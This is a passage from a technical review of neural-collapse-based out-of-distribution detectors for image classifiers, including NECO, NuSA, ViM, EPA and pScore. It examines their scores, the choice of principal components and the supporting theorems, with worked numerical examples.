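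Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. This stops a few coordinates with large values from dominating the PCA, but it can also prevent PCA from finding the class-mean subspace. In the example, suppose the third coordinate of the ID features varies slightly and independently of the other two. After standardising, all three coordinates have a variance of one, and PCA can no longer distinguish the class plane from the free direction. Real coordinates rarely line up with the frame so neatly, so the effect should be milder in practice. Still, two implementations of NECO that differ only in this preprocessing can rank the same inputs differently.

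### NuSA, ViM and EPA

Several other detectors divide a feature vector into a part inside an ID subspace and a residual outside it. By Pythagoras, the two parts satisfy

(‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖)² + (residual length / ‖h‖)² = 1

The ratio and the residual's share of the length therefore contain the same information if they use the same subspace and origin. Ben Ammar and colleagues say an advantage of NECO is that it doesn't have to find the null space, the set of directions that the last layer ignores. This advantage is convenience, since measuring the part of the vector inside the subspace also determines the part outside it. The methods differ in their choice of subspace, their origin, whether they divide by the full length, and how they use the logits.

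**NuSA.** The oldest of the three is null space analysis, which Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, introduced. Its score is also a projected length divided by a full length, but the subspace is the span of a layer's weight vectors:

NuSA(x) = ‖P_W h‖ / ‖h‖

where P_W projects onto that span. The motivation was that adding any null-space vector to h leaves the logits exactly as they were. An image can therefore become unrecognisable to a person while the classifier's output stays the same.

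In a collapsed network the weight vectors line up with the centred class means, so their span is the class-mean subspace, and NuSA gives the same values as NECO's ratio on the example vectors. NuSA needs no PCA and no choice of d, but it fails when there are more classes than feature dimensions. For example, a thousand weight vectors in 768 dimensions will normally span the whole space, so every input scores 1. Ben Ammar and colleagues report a useful NuSA result for such a network, so their version probably used a smaller subspace. Their formula for NuSA also leaves out the squares under the root, which makes it depend on the scale of the features.

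The original NuSA was not post-hoc, because Cook and colleagues added the score, summed over the fully connected layers, to the training loss. This penalty pushes features into the null space, but the classification loss counteracts it for the parts of the features needed to recognise the known classes. At test time, a low score indicates an outlier.

NuSA was tested on CIFAR-10, with some classes treated as known and the rest as outliers. Averaged over all 252 ways to choose five known classes, its results beat those of several dedicated outlier detectors but fell short of others, including one based on distances to nearest neighbours. The test was easier than it looks because the "unknown" classes had shaped the features, which came from a larger network that had already learned all ten classes.

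**ViM.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, used principal components, as NECO does, but measured the part outside them. They first move the origin to the point

o = −(Wᵀ)⁺ b

where the columns of W are the class weights, b holds the biases and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. With h measured from o, the logits are plain inner products with no bias term. The residual is the length of the component of h outside the first d principal directions, and ViM (virtual-logit matching) turns it into the logit of an extra, "unknown" class:

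z_0 = α × residual

The constant α is the sum of MaxLogit over a sample of training images divided by the sum of their residuals, which gives the new logit the same average size as the largest real one. The softmax probability of the extra class is the ViM score, so high values indicate OOD inputs. The probability ranks inputs in the same order as

α × residual − ln(e^{z_1} + … + e^{z_C})

The second term is the energy score, a smoothed version of MaxLogit. ViM is a difference between a geometric term and a logit term, whereas NECO with MaxLogit is a product. ViM also does not divide the residual by the length of the feature vector. Five times a is (4.5, 0.5, 1), which points in the same direction as a but has a residual of 1.0, larger than b's 0.9, so the residual alone would rank it as more unfamiliar than b.

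Let a stand for the training data in the example. Its MaxLogit is 0.9 and its residual is 0.2, so α = 4.5. The ViM probabilities are 0.40 for a, 0.95 for b, 0.24 for c and 0.25 for d. ViM flags b as unfamiliar but rates c and d as more familiar than a, despite their weak logits. Longer weight vectors would not reverse this order. The choice of α gives the extra class the same logit as a's best class, and when a vector has no residual, its best class always has a logit at least as high as the extra class's.

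*ViM*'s experiments contain a milder case of the same problem. For BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, the average residual was 8.16 for texture photographs and 4.65 for iNaturalist. The residual alone detected textures with an AUROC of 97.7%, but iNaturalist with 76.8%. MaxLogit did better on iNaturalist (86.8%) than on textures (81.7%). Wang and colleagues list small residuals as a limitation of ViM.

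**EPA.** Entropy-enhanced principal angle, from Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to NECO's ratio. It uses the angle itself,

θ = arccos(‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖)

and since the arccosine only reverses the order, the angle and the ratio give the same AUROC if they share a subspace and an origin. EPA adds the entropy H of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes:

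EPA(x) = βθ + H

High values again indicate OOD inputs. The constant β is the largest entropy in a sample of training images divided by the smallest angle. Because β depends on two extreme images, a single training image that lies almost exactly in the subspace could make it so large that entropy has no influence. But in the published experiments, this choice performed about as well as hand-tuned values.

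If a again represents the training data, β is 4.0, and the EPA scores are 1.8 for a, 6.4 for b, 1.05 for c and 1.10 for d. Entropy alone would separate c and d from a, but the angle term outweighs it. A perfect fit to the subspace can make up for weak logits in EPA's sum, but not in NECO's product, where the fit multiplies MaxLogit by at most one.

EPA uses the same origin o as ViM. If the example's global mean is (2, 2, 2) and the biases cancel it, then o is (2, 2, 0), which differs from the mean only in the direction that the class weights ignore. Zhang and colleagues show that o and the global mean differ only in this way for any collapsed network, and argue that measuring from o makes ID features longer and so reduces their angles.

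The added length reduces the angle only if the subspace contains the direction from o to μ_G. Otherwise, the angle of m1 in the example would increase from 0 to 63 degrees. EPA runs PCA on the features measured from o, without subtracting their mean, so a large offset normally appears among the leading components. The frame spans C − 1 dimensions, and the offset brings the total to C.

In the tests where the angle alone had an average AUROC of 90.9%, the full EPA score averaged 92.7%. Replacing o with the global mean lowered this to 90.4%, slightly below the angle alone. The choice of origin therefore affected AUROC at least as much as the entropy term did, and the published description of NECO is unclear about which origin it uses.

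### How many components to keep

The best values of d that Ben Ammar and colleagues found are far from C − 1 (9 for CIFAR-10), which would be the best value if the simplex frame were what makes NECO work. The table gives the best d for each test set or, for ImageNet, the range over five OOD datasets.

| ID data | Network | Feature dimensions | Frame dimensions | Best d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 768 | 9 | 40 (CIFAR-100), 100 (SVHN) |
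| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 512 | 9 | 130 (CIFAR-100), 250 (SVHN) |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B | 768 | 99 | 130 (CIFAR-10), 260 (SVHN) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 512 | 99 | 150 (CIFAR-10), 470 (SVHN) |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B | 768 | 999 | 140 to 490 |
| ImageNet-1K | SwinV2 | 1,024 | 999 | 70 to 670 |
| ImageNet-1K | DeiT-B | 768 | 999 | 370 to 730 |

SwinV2 and DeiT are two other vision transformers. All the values are multiples of ten, so the search may not have included d = 9.

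On the CIFAR sets, the best subspace is always larger than the frame, probably because new ID images scatter around their class means in directions outside the frame. Extra components cover that scatter, so fewer ID images get a low ratio. The subspace is then better described as the region where ID features vary than as the span of the class means.

Extra components can also make OOD features harder to detect, because they cover more of the space in which those features could differ from ID features. With d = 470, even a random direction in 512 dimensions keeps on average 92% of its squared length after projection. The ratio then depends only on how much of the feature lies in the 42 directions in which the ID features vary least, so NECO in effect becomes a residual detector.

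On ImageNet, the best d is always smaller than the frame's 999 dimensions. For SwinV2 with ImageNet-O as the OOD data, it is 70. In an exact frame for 1,000 classes, 70 components would hold, on average, only 7% of a class mean's squared length. The strong results with so few components suggest that the network's features vary mainly in a few directions, unlike a simplex frame, which spreads equally across all its dimensions. Most of the detection performance may also have come from MaxLogit.

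For the main results, Ben Ammar and colleagues chose d separately for each combination of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset by minimising FPR95 on the same OOD data they report, which is tuning on the test set. The five ImageNet results for the ViT, for example, use four different values of d, and so four different detectors. An operator has to choose one d without knowing which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive next.

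Ben Ammar and colleagues reply that both metrics stay fairly stable once d passes a threshold, and that one value per network and ID dataset would still give state-of-the-art results. If the curves are that flat, the tuning gained little. But for scores that include MaxLogit, some of the flatness is automatic, because as d approaches D, the ratio approaches 1 for every input and the product approaches MaxLogit. A flat curve at high d may therefore show only that MaxLogit is a decent detector.

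The NECO paper also suggests a way to choose the number of components, d, without OOD data, by keeping enough to explain at least 90% of the variance of the training features. In a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network, each of the nine frame directions holds a ninth of the variance. Eight of them hold 89%, so the rule would give d = 9. It could give the reported optima of 40 to 250 only if the training features were still far from collapse. The main results do not use the rule, so they do not show how much it would reduce performance.

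ViM has a simpler rule for choosing d. In their tests, Wang and colleagues use 1,000 components for networks with more than 1,500 feature dimensions and 512 for the others, and they found performance robust to the choice. They also allow d to be tuned on a held-out OOD dataset. *In or Out?* (2023), which examines how researchers evaluate detectors on ImageNet, follows a similar rule and keeps half the dimensions when a network has fewer than 768. When Ben Ammar and colleagues ran ViM on vision transformers, they used its recommended fixed values but changed NECO's d for each test set. This gave NECO an advantage of unknown size.

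### What MaxLogit contributes

Ben Ammar and colleagues compared the ratio and the product on ImageNet-1K with five OOD datasets: ImageNet-O, textures, iNaturalist, and the scene collections SUN and Places365. The table shows their average AUROC in percent for the ratio, the product, and MaxLogit alone.

| Network | Ratio alone | MaxLogit alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 91.51 | 92.99 | 94.05 |
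| SwinV2 | 78.31 | 76.75 | 80.56 |
| DeiT-B | 60.10 | 75.86 | 77.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.85 | 69.54 | 78.89 |

The product of the ratio and MaxLogit has the highest average for all four networks. On DeiT, nearly all of its performance comes from MaxLogit, since the ratio alone is not much better than chance and adds only 1.6 points. The best evidence that the two parts complement each other comes from ResNet-50, where the product beats each by at least seven points.

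With ResNet-50, the gain arises because the product of MaxLogit and the ratio scores close to the better of the two on both ImageNet-O and SUN. On ImageNet-O, MaxLogit is at chance with 51%, the ratio reaches 71%, and the product reaches 70%. On SUN, MaxLogit reaches 74%, the ratio only 60%, and the product 76%. Multiplication doesn't always help, though, and for the ViT on iNaturalist it raised FPR95 from 1.5% to 3.3%.

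Ben Ammar and colleagues describe the multiplication by MaxLogit partly as a calibration that vision transformers need and partly as a way to add information about classes. Only the second description can explain a change in AUROC, which depends on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant would preserve that order, but MaxLogit differs from input to input and so can change it.

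Under full collapse, it is possible to write out what the product measures. Suppose h is centred, the biases cancel the global mean, all weight vectors have length w, and d = C − 1. Let θ be the angle between h and the class-mean subspace, and φ the angle, within that subspace, between the projection of h and the predicted class's direction. Then

ratio = cos θ

MaxLogit = w ‖h‖ cos θ cos φ

product = w ‖h‖ cos²θ cos φ

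MaxLogit thus already contains the ratio as a factor, so the ratio appears twice in the product. The product rejects the short vector d and the ambiguous vector c because of MaxLogit's other two factors, the length of the feature and its direction within the subspace. If every OOD feature were exactly orthogonal to the frame, as a strict reading of NC5 requires, NECO would be unnecessary, because its logits would all be zero and MaxLogit alone would detect it.

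NECO multiplies the ratio by MaxLogit, so a 3% change in either factor changes the score by 3%. In Abrahao's ResNet-18 measurements, the average ratio was only about 3% lower for near-OOD images than for ID training images. Wherever MaxLogit varies widely from image to image, it will therefore determine most of the ranking.

Multiplication also causes a problem when the largest logit is negative. With a MaxLogit of −2, a ratio of 1 gives −2 and a ratio of 0.5 gives −1, so the worse fit gets the higher score. This can't happen under full collapse, because the logits then sum to zero and the largest is at least zero, but it can happen in an ordinary network. A later variant, *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), complements the geometric score with the energy score instead of MaxLogit and applies the idea to individual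 pixels of road scenes.

A ViT-B has too few feature dimensions for a 1,000-class frame, and Ben Ammar and colleagues use this to explain why the ratio needs to be multiplied by MaxLogit on ImageNet. By this explanation, networks with enough dimensions should gain less from the multiplication, but the results do not follow that pattern. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, twice what the frame needs, and gains 7.0 points, while the ViT gains only 2.5. SwinV2, whose 1,024 dimensions are just enough, gains 2.3.

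DeiT also doesn't fit this explanation, because it has 768 dimensions, like the ViT, but gains 17.3 points. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that DeiT's training, in which the network also learns from another network's outputs, may have hindered its collapse. That may be right, but it is a different explanation from a lack of dimensions. ResNet-50 might also have collapsed poorly for some other reason, since having enough dimensions for a frame does not guarantee that one forms. A simpler explanation fits all four networks. The ratio discards a feature's length and its direction within the subspace, and MaxLogit restores both.

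## What the theorems prove about unfamiliar inputs

Most mathematical explanations of neural collapse use a simplified model in which only the training images have features. That model cannot predict where the features of OOD inputs lie, so any theorem about those features needs an extra assumption. The theorem behind NECO and a later one about forgetting both assume orthogonality itself.

### The unconstrained features model

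Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced the simplified model. It leaves out the images and every layer except the last. The optimizer chooses the feature vector h_i of each training image directly, together with the last layer's weights W and biases b, to minimise the squared error

½ Σ ‖W h_i + b − y_i‖²

Here y_i has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, and the sum is over the training images. In a simulation with three classes, three images per class and 15 feature dimensions, gradient descent starting near the origin approached a fully collapsed solution.

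Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, justify the model by arguing that modern networks have enough parameters to fit their features to almost any training data. They also note that this loss has infinitely many minimisers, many of them not collapsed. They prove that if a penalty on the squared lengths of the features and weights is added, every minimiser is collapsed, unless the penalty is so strong that it shrinks all the features to zero.

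The loss does not depend on the features of images outside the training set, so it can be at its minimum wherever those features lie. Mixon and colleagues define their features only on the training set and write that such a choice has "no hope of generalizing to a test set".

Adding an unlabelled image to the penalised version does not help much. Its feature would appear only in the penalty, so the optimizer would set it to zero. A real network cannot set one image's feature independently of the others, because the same weights produce the features of familiar and unfamiliar images.

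Later theories model the network's layers instead of treating the features as free variables. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) lists several and notes their restrictions, such as requiring a specific training algorithm or form of regularisation. These theories are meant to explain why neural collapse occurs, not where a collapsed network places inputs from an unknown class.

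### The theorem behind NECO

Ben Ammar and colleagues state their theorem for an ID test set and an OOD dataset, assuming NC1, NC2 and NC5. They conclude that, for some number of principal components d much smaller than the feature dimension D, NECO's ratio is zero for μ_OOD and nonzero for every ID input with a nonzero feature.

These premises are strong, because test features collapse less than training features, and d is far below D only when there are far fewer classes than feature dimensions.

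The proof uses a lemma which states that PCA projection preserves right angles. In the paper's appendix, the d principal directions are the columns of P, so the projection of a vector z is Pᵀz. For two orthogonal vectors, the argument is

(Pᵀz₁) · (Pᵀz₂) = z₁ᵀ P Pᵀ z₂ = z₁ᵀ z₂ = 0

The middle step replaces PPᵀ with the D × D identity matrix. But PPᵀ has rank d, so it can equal the identity only if d = D, when PCA discards nothing. The orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) show the error, because their projections onto the first axis are both 1, and the product of those projections is 1 instead of 0. If PPᵀ equaled the identity, the projection would preserve every vector's length, and NECO would give every input a ratio of 1.

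In fact, the inner product of two vectors equals the inner product of their parts inside the subspace plus the inner product of their parts outside it. If the vectors are orthogonal, these two terms sum to zero, but neither has to be zero. Both are zero when one of the orthogonal vectors lies entirely inside the subspace, which is the only case the theorem requires.

### Whether the class means can be an orthogonal basis

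The proof also claims that the class means form an orthogonal basis. Centred means in a simplex frame are not orthogonal, because the cosine between any two of them is −1/(C − 1). They also sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent and cannot be a basis.

The raw class means can be orthogonal. Each one is the global mean plus a centred mean, μ_c = μ_G + m_c. If μ_G is orthogonal to the frame and the centred means have length L, the inner product of two different raw means is

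μ_c · μ_k = ‖μ_G‖² − L²/(C − 1)

This is zero exactly when ‖μ_G‖ = L/√(C − 1). In the three-class example, the global mean would have to be (0, 0, 0.707) or its negative. With three or more classes, the raw means can be orthogonal only if μ_G has length L/√(C − 1) and is orthogonal to every centred mean. This is because orthogonal raw means require μ_G · m_c + μ_G · m_k to have the same value for every pair of classes, which makes all the products μ_G · m_c equal. Since the centred means sum to zero, each product is then zero.

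Whether training leads to such a global mean depends on the loss and the biases. Tirer and Bruna prove that, in the unconstrained features model with squared error and no biases, the raw class means are orthogonal and equally long. If biases are trained without a penalty, the global mean is zero and the raw means form a simplex frame, but if the biases are penalized, the raw means may form neither shape. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, earlier work found a simplex frame with or without biases. The raw class means are therefore orthogonal only under a particular kind of training, and their orthogonality does not follow from NC1 and NC2.

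### A shorter proof and its limits

The conclusion about μ_OOD needs neither the lemma nor an orthogonal basis. Let P project onto the span of the raw class means. The projection of μ_OOD is then some combination a_1 μ_1 + … + a_C μ_C. A projection's squared length equals its inner product with the original vector, so

‖Pμ_OOD‖² = a_1 (μ_1 · μ_OOD) + … + a_C (μ_C · μ_OOD) = 0

because NC5 makes every term zero. A fully collapsed ID feature equals its class mean, which lies in the span, so its ratio is 1. This separation is even stronger than the published conclusion, which only requires a nonzero ratio for ID inputs.

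The shorter proof relies on ID features lying in a small subspace and on μ_OOD being orthogonal to it. It doesn't use NC2, so the separation would be just as complete if the class means had unequal lengths and angles. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the simplex shape helps NECO.

Ordinary PCA subtracts the mean first, so it finds the span of the centred class means, which has C − 1 dimensions in a simplex frame. The ratio of μ_OOD is still zero, because a vector orthogonal to all the raw means is orthogonal to their differences too. However, an ID input can now get a ratio of zero as well if the detector projects its raw feature. If the global mean in the three-class example is (−1, 0, 1), the raw mean of class 1 is (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to the class plane. (A fourth coordinate would leave room for μ_OOD.)

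The published proof sets d = C, one more than the C − 1 directions in which collapsed features vary. The last principal direction is then arbitrary and could be the direction of μ_OOD. On the CIFAR sets, the best-performing d is larger than C. NC5 does not limit how much of μ_OOD lies in the additional directions, so the theorem does not apply to these values of d.

It also requires exact orthogonality, and small cosines are a poor substitute when there are many classes. In a simplex frame, the squared cosines between a centred vector and the C centred class means add up to C/(C − 1) times its squared ratio. If every cosine is either ε or −ε, then

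ratio = ε √(C − 1)

Cosines of size 0.1 correspond to a ratio of 0.3 with ten classes and 0.995 with a hundred. A vector can therefore be almost orthogonal to each class mean and still lie almost entirely inside the subspace they span.

The theorem concerns only the mean of an OOD dataset, but some later descriptions omit this restriction. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, ID/OOD orthogonality implies that OOD features concentrate near the origin after projection onto the ID subspace. That would follow if each OOD feature were orthogonal to the subspace, but it does not follow from the orthogonality of their mean.

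### Forgotten classes as OOD inputs

A more ambitious theory comes from research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) proposes that images of a forgotten class behave like images of a class the network never learned. If so, a theory of forgetting would also describe the features of OOD inputs.

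They define a class as OOD for a network if its mean feature is orthogonal to the class-mean subspace S, the span of the centred means of the classes in the current training data. Applying the condition to each unknown class separately improves on NC5, because different unknown classes then cannot cancel one another out.

Lanzillotta and colleagues present their definition as NC5 in a different form, but it is weaker in another respect because it uses centred class means. A mean feature orthogonal to the centred means can still have large cosines with the raw class means if they share a large component outside S.

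The definition also requires orthogonality, so an unknown class whose mean lies partly in S is not OOD in this sense, and the theorems do not apply to it. The theorems assume orthogonality and derive its consequences, although Lanzillotta and colleagues describe their work as "formally establishing orthogonality". Whether real unknown classes meet the condition has to be measured.

The theorems imply that, for a collapsed network without biases, a class is OOD if and only if its average output is uniform, meaning that its average logits for all the known classes are equal. The weight vectors are proportional to the centred class means, so the average logits are proportional to the inner products of those means with the unknown class's mean feature. Because the centred means add up to zero, so do the average logits. They can therefore be equal only if they are all zero, which happens exactly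 when the mean feature is orthogonal to S.

Lanzillotta and colleagues call such a class "maximally uncertain", but this is true only of its average logits. In the example, three inputs from one unknown class could have features exactly equal to the three class means, one input per mean. If the weight vectors are ten times as long as the class means, each input has one logit of 10 and two of −5, so the classifier is almost 100% confident in each prediction even though the average logits are all zero.

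### What the CIFAR-100 measurement found

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the comparison between forgotten and unseen classes by splitting CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and training a ResNet-18 on one task at a time, without reusing images from earlier tasks. Every 100 steps, they projected the centred mean of each class onto S and averaged the projection lengths within each task.

The projections of future classes were close to zero. The projections of past classes dropped sharply soon after training moved to the next task, and then matched those of future classes. The researchers ran the same measurement on Tiny ImageNet and on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs.

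This is better evidence for orthogonality than OrthoDev, because it uses centred means and treats each unknown class separately. However, it measures the length of the projection, not its share of the mean's full length, so a short class mean has a short projection whatever its direction. The subspace also has only nine dimensions, out of 512 in the feature space, so even a random direction would have only about 13% of its length in it.

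The sharp drop may also come from a change in S itself. When a new task begins, S becomes the span of the new classes' means, so the projection of a past class onto S can shrink even if the features of that class have hardly moved.

### The effect of weight decay

The main theorem of Lanzillotta and colleagues describes what happens to an OOD class when training continues after collapse. It involves weight decay, which shrinks all the network's weights slightly at every step. Let η be the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay, t_0 the step at which collapse is complete, and L the length of the centred class means. Then the mean feature of the OOD class is

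mean(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t_0) × mean(t_0)

and its variance, up to constant factors, is

L² + (1 − ηλ)^(2(t − t_0))

The mean shrinks exponentially toward zero. One part of the variance shrinks as well, but the other scales with L² and remains as long as the class means keep their length. (The theorem calls this quantity the class-mean norm, but the proof uses the squared length.)

The exponential decay can be slow. In the CIFAR-100 experiments with ResNet-18, the learning rate was 0.1 and the weight decay 0.0001, so each step multiplies the mean by 0.99999. A task of 5,000 images, trained for 200 epochs in batches of 64, takes about 15,600 steps. According to the formula, the mean shrinks by only 14% over that time, which is too little to explain a sharp drop soon after a change of task.

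The rate is uncertain because the proof treats features as proportional to the weights. In a ReLU network with k layers and no biases, halving every weight divides the features by 2ᵏ. For small steps, each step would then multiply the features by about 1 − kηλ, so they would decay about k times as fast. Normalisation layers also change the rate, because they can cancel a change in the scale of the preceding weights.

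A more serious gap concerns the claim that, apart from weight decay, training leaves the part of a feature outside S unchanged. The argument for it has three steps:

1. After collapse, the classifier's weight vectors span S, so a change in a feature outside S has no effect on the logits or the loss.
2. The gradient of the loss therefore has no component along any change to the network's parameters that moves the training features only outside S.
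3. Gradient descent therefore never moves the part outside S.

The third step does not follow from the second, because a single parameter can change both parts of a feature. For example, suppose a network with one adjustable number θ turns an input x into the feature (θx, θ) and learns to tell x = 1 from x = −1. The centred class means are (θ, 0) and (−θ, 0), so S is the first axis. If the weight vectors are (w, 0) and (−w, 0), all four properties of neural collapse hold exactly.

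The input x = 0 has the feature (0, θ), which is orthogonal to S, so it is OOD by the definition. Training with cross-entropy and a little weight decay moves θ toward a nonzero value where their effects balance. Contrary to the theorem, the OOD feature therefore does not shrink to zero.

The result therefore also requires that updates to the network do not carry over from S to the directions outside it. The proof covers only training inputs, so applying the result to OOD inputs assumes that it holds for them too. A real network might approximately satisfy both conditions, but neural collapse alone does not guarantee them.

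### Where the remaining variance lies

The most important detail for NECO is that the surviving variance of OOD features lies inside the class-mean subspace S, where ID features are also expected to lie. The proof splits each OOD feature into a part inside S and a part outside it. The variance outside S shrinks with weight decay, and the variance inside S scales with L².

The proof expresses the part of an OOD input inside S as a combination of the centred class means and assumes that the coefficients keep the same covariance during training. Under this assumption, the spread inside S grows or shrinks in proportion to the class means. The proof therefore does not show that OOD inputs must spread out inside S.

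Lanzillotta and colleagues do not draw a conclusion for NECO, but one follows from their theorem if its assumptions hold. Take an OOD class with equal numbers of inputs at

(1, 0, r), (−1/2, 0.866, r) and (−1/2, −0.866, r)

where r is the part outside the class plane, which shrinks with weight decay. NECO's ratio for each input is 1/√(1 + r²). It is 0.45 for r = 2, 0.89 for r = 0.5 and 0.995 for r = 0.1. The mean of the class is (0, 0, r), and its ratio is zero in all three cases.

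By this inference, the ratios of individual OOD inputs approach 1 as training continues, while the ratio of their mean remains zero. NECO's ratio would therefore get worse at separating OOD inputs from ID inputs, even though the orthogonality condition holds throughout. In the limit, the mean becomes the zero vector, for which the ratio is undefined.

The inference depends on the assumption about the coefficients. If the inside part of OOD features shrank faster than the outside part, the ratios would approach zero, as NECO requires. The theorem does not establish whether this happens, because its assumption of constant covariance rules it out.

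The paper also shows that weight decay makes two OOD classes harder to separate with a linear classifier. The difference between the class means lies outside S and shrinks with weight decay, while the spread inside S acts as noise. Elsewhere, Lanzillotta and colleagues describe the OOD part of the features as contributing variance in the directions outside S, which conflicts with their proof.

Their experiments can't establish whether this inference holds, because they measure S and its complement using class means, not individual features. Abrahao's measurements of individual features fit the inference, since the features of OOD images in a ResNet-18 had about 95% of their length inside the ID subspace. But these measurements come from a finished network, so they can't show whether that share rose during training.

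### Theorems with other assumptions

Two papers from 2026 also prove results about OOD features. One of Abrahao's theorems is about artificial features made by shuffling each coordinate separately across ID features. Shuffling doesn't change the average of any coordinate, so the expected shuffled feature is the global mean μ_G.

The theorem also includes the claim that μ_G is orthogonal to every centred class mean, but this does not follow from the simplex frame. For example, if μ_G = (2, 2, 2) and one centred class mean is m1 = (1, 0, 0), their inner product is 2, not 0. The claim holds if the raw class means also have equal length. Even then it is about an average, and Abrahao notes that the cosine between individual shuffled features and the nearest class mean varies widely.

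Another of Abrahao's theorems does concern individual inputs, but it assumes that each OOD feature is orthogonal to all the weight vectors and that each ID feature lies in their span. By Pythagoras, the distance between an ID feature of length r_ID and an OOD feature of length r_OOD is then

√(r_ID² + r_OOD²)

The distance is the same for every class. Abrahao uses this to explain a failure of the training method that pushes OOD features out of the span. With this method, a detector based on the distance to the nearest training features had an AUROC of 14% on CIFAR-10, far worse than guessing.

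Orthogonality alone cannot explain that result. In a fully collapsed network, a new ID feature would coincide with the training features of its class, while an OOD feature would be at least r_ID away, so the detector would work perfectly. Abrahao acknowledges that the outcome also depends on how tightly the ID features cluster.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the opposite assumption in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. They study networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs. Features that all the classes share, such as the look of a microscope slide, do not help such a network tell the classes apart, so training tends to suppress them. The network may then fail to detect that a new image comes from an entirely different source.

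Their theorem compares the nearest-neighbour distances of ID and OOD inputs. Let ε measure how much the two groups differ inside the class subspace, and let τ² limit the average squared length outside it. The average amount by which one would have to shift the ID scores to reproduce the OOD scores is then at most

ε + 4τ²

If both terms are small, the two groups get nearly the same scores. Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound for scores based on logits and describe both bounds as diagnostic tools rather than sharp guarantees.

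Detection can be good even when scores differ only slightly, because AUROC depends only on their order. Suppose every ID feature sits exactly on its class mean, and every OOD feature sits a distance τ from a class mean in a direction outside the subspace. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0 and τ, so AUROC is 1 however small τ is. NECO's ratio, measured from the global mean, would also separate the two groups perfectly. The example also shows that the τ² term suits squared distances, since τ exceeds 4τ² when τ is below 1/4. The theorem limits detection only when the ID scores vary by more than the gap between ID and OOD scores.

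Yang and colleagues also measured how much of a ResNet-50's features lies outside the class subspace, on five splits of each of eight single-domain datasets. The average was higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs in 38 of the 40 splits. Like the CIFAR-10 measurements, this suggests a difference in degree rather than orthogonality.

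## Alignment with the predicted class's weight vector

An OOD feature can lie almost entirely inside the class-mean subspace and still point between the known classes, as the features of typical OOD images did in Abrahao's ResNet-18 measurements. NECO's ratio cannot detect such an input, but Liu and Qin's pScore can, because it measures the angle between the centred feature and the weight vector of the predicted class. The full version of their detector, NCI (neural collapse inspired), adds a term for the length of the feature.

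### From neural collapse to the weight vectors

The theorem behind pScore concerns training images. It assumes NC1 and NC3, and concludes that the centred feature of every training image in class c approaches a multiple of that class's weight vector:

h − μ_G → λ_c w_c, where λ_c = ‖m_c‖ / ‖w_c‖

The proof has three steps:

1. Σ_W is an average of matrices of the form (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ. None of them has a negative eigenvalue, so they cannot cancel one another. If their average tends to zero, each of them does too, and every h approaches its class mean μ_c.
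2. The centred feature h − μ_G therefore approaches the centred class mean m_c, and by NC3 the direction of m_c approaches the direction of w_c.
3. By the triangle inequality, the gap between (h − μ_G)/‖m_c‖ and w_c/‖w_c‖ is at most the sum of the two gaps in step 2, measured in units of ‖m_c‖. It therefore tends to zero, and multiplying by ‖m_c‖ gives the theorem.

The argument holds only if the length of m_c stays away from zero and remains bounded. The upper bound matters only for the final multiplication, and a detector that uses directions does not need it.

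Like the theorem behind NECO, this theorem does not rely on NC2, the simplex arrangement of the class means. Features would align with the weight vectors just as well if the class means had unequal lengths and angles.

Individual images can also be slow to reach the limit that the theorem describes. The sum of the diagonal entries of Σ_W is the average squared distance between a training feature and its class mean. With N training images, one image can be up to √N times as far from its class mean as the root-mean-square distance. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √N is about 224.

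### The step to unseen images

The theorem does not cover new images, and Liu and Qin present the extension to them as a hypothesis. ID test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so their features should align with the weights in a similar way. The training that aligned features with weights did not include OOD images, so their features should align less well.

To test this, Liu and Qin followed a ResNet-18 through its training on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. They computed the cosine between each centred feature and the weight vector of the predicted class, and averaged it over each dataset. The ID average was higher throughout, with a visible gap by epoch 50. That epoch is halfway through the training schedule they give for their plots, and is when the learning rate first drops.

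These curves are limited evidence because they come from one network and one far-OOD dataset, and because two averages can differ even when the individual values overlap heavily. Wu and colleagues' averages for an ordinarily trained network support the same conclusion.

A two-dimensional map of the features also shows CIFAR-10 images near the weight vectors and SVHN images elsewhere. Liu and Qin made the map with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the map adds little evidence. The best support comes from their detection results on ImageNet, where three different measures of closeness to the weight vector each ranked ID images above OOD images more often than not on all five OOD datasets.

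### pScore and its cones

The score is the cosine multiplied by the length of the weight vector:

pScore = cos(w_c, h − μ_G) × ‖w_c‖ = w_c · (h − μ_G) / ‖h − μ_G‖

where c is the predicted class. Geometrically, it is the length of the projection of w_c onto the direction of the centred feature, with a minus sign if the two point apart. With a threshold τ, the detector accepts an input if

cos(w_c, h − μ_G) ≥ τ / ‖w_c‖

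The accepted features of each class form a cone around its weight vector, with its tip at the global mean and no limit on length. A longer weight vector gives a wider cone. With τ = 0.8, the detector accepts features within 37 degrees of a weight vector of length 1, and within 50 degrees of one of length 1.25. If a class's weight vector had length 0.75, acceptance would require a cosine above 1, so the detector would flag every input that the classifier assigns to that class.

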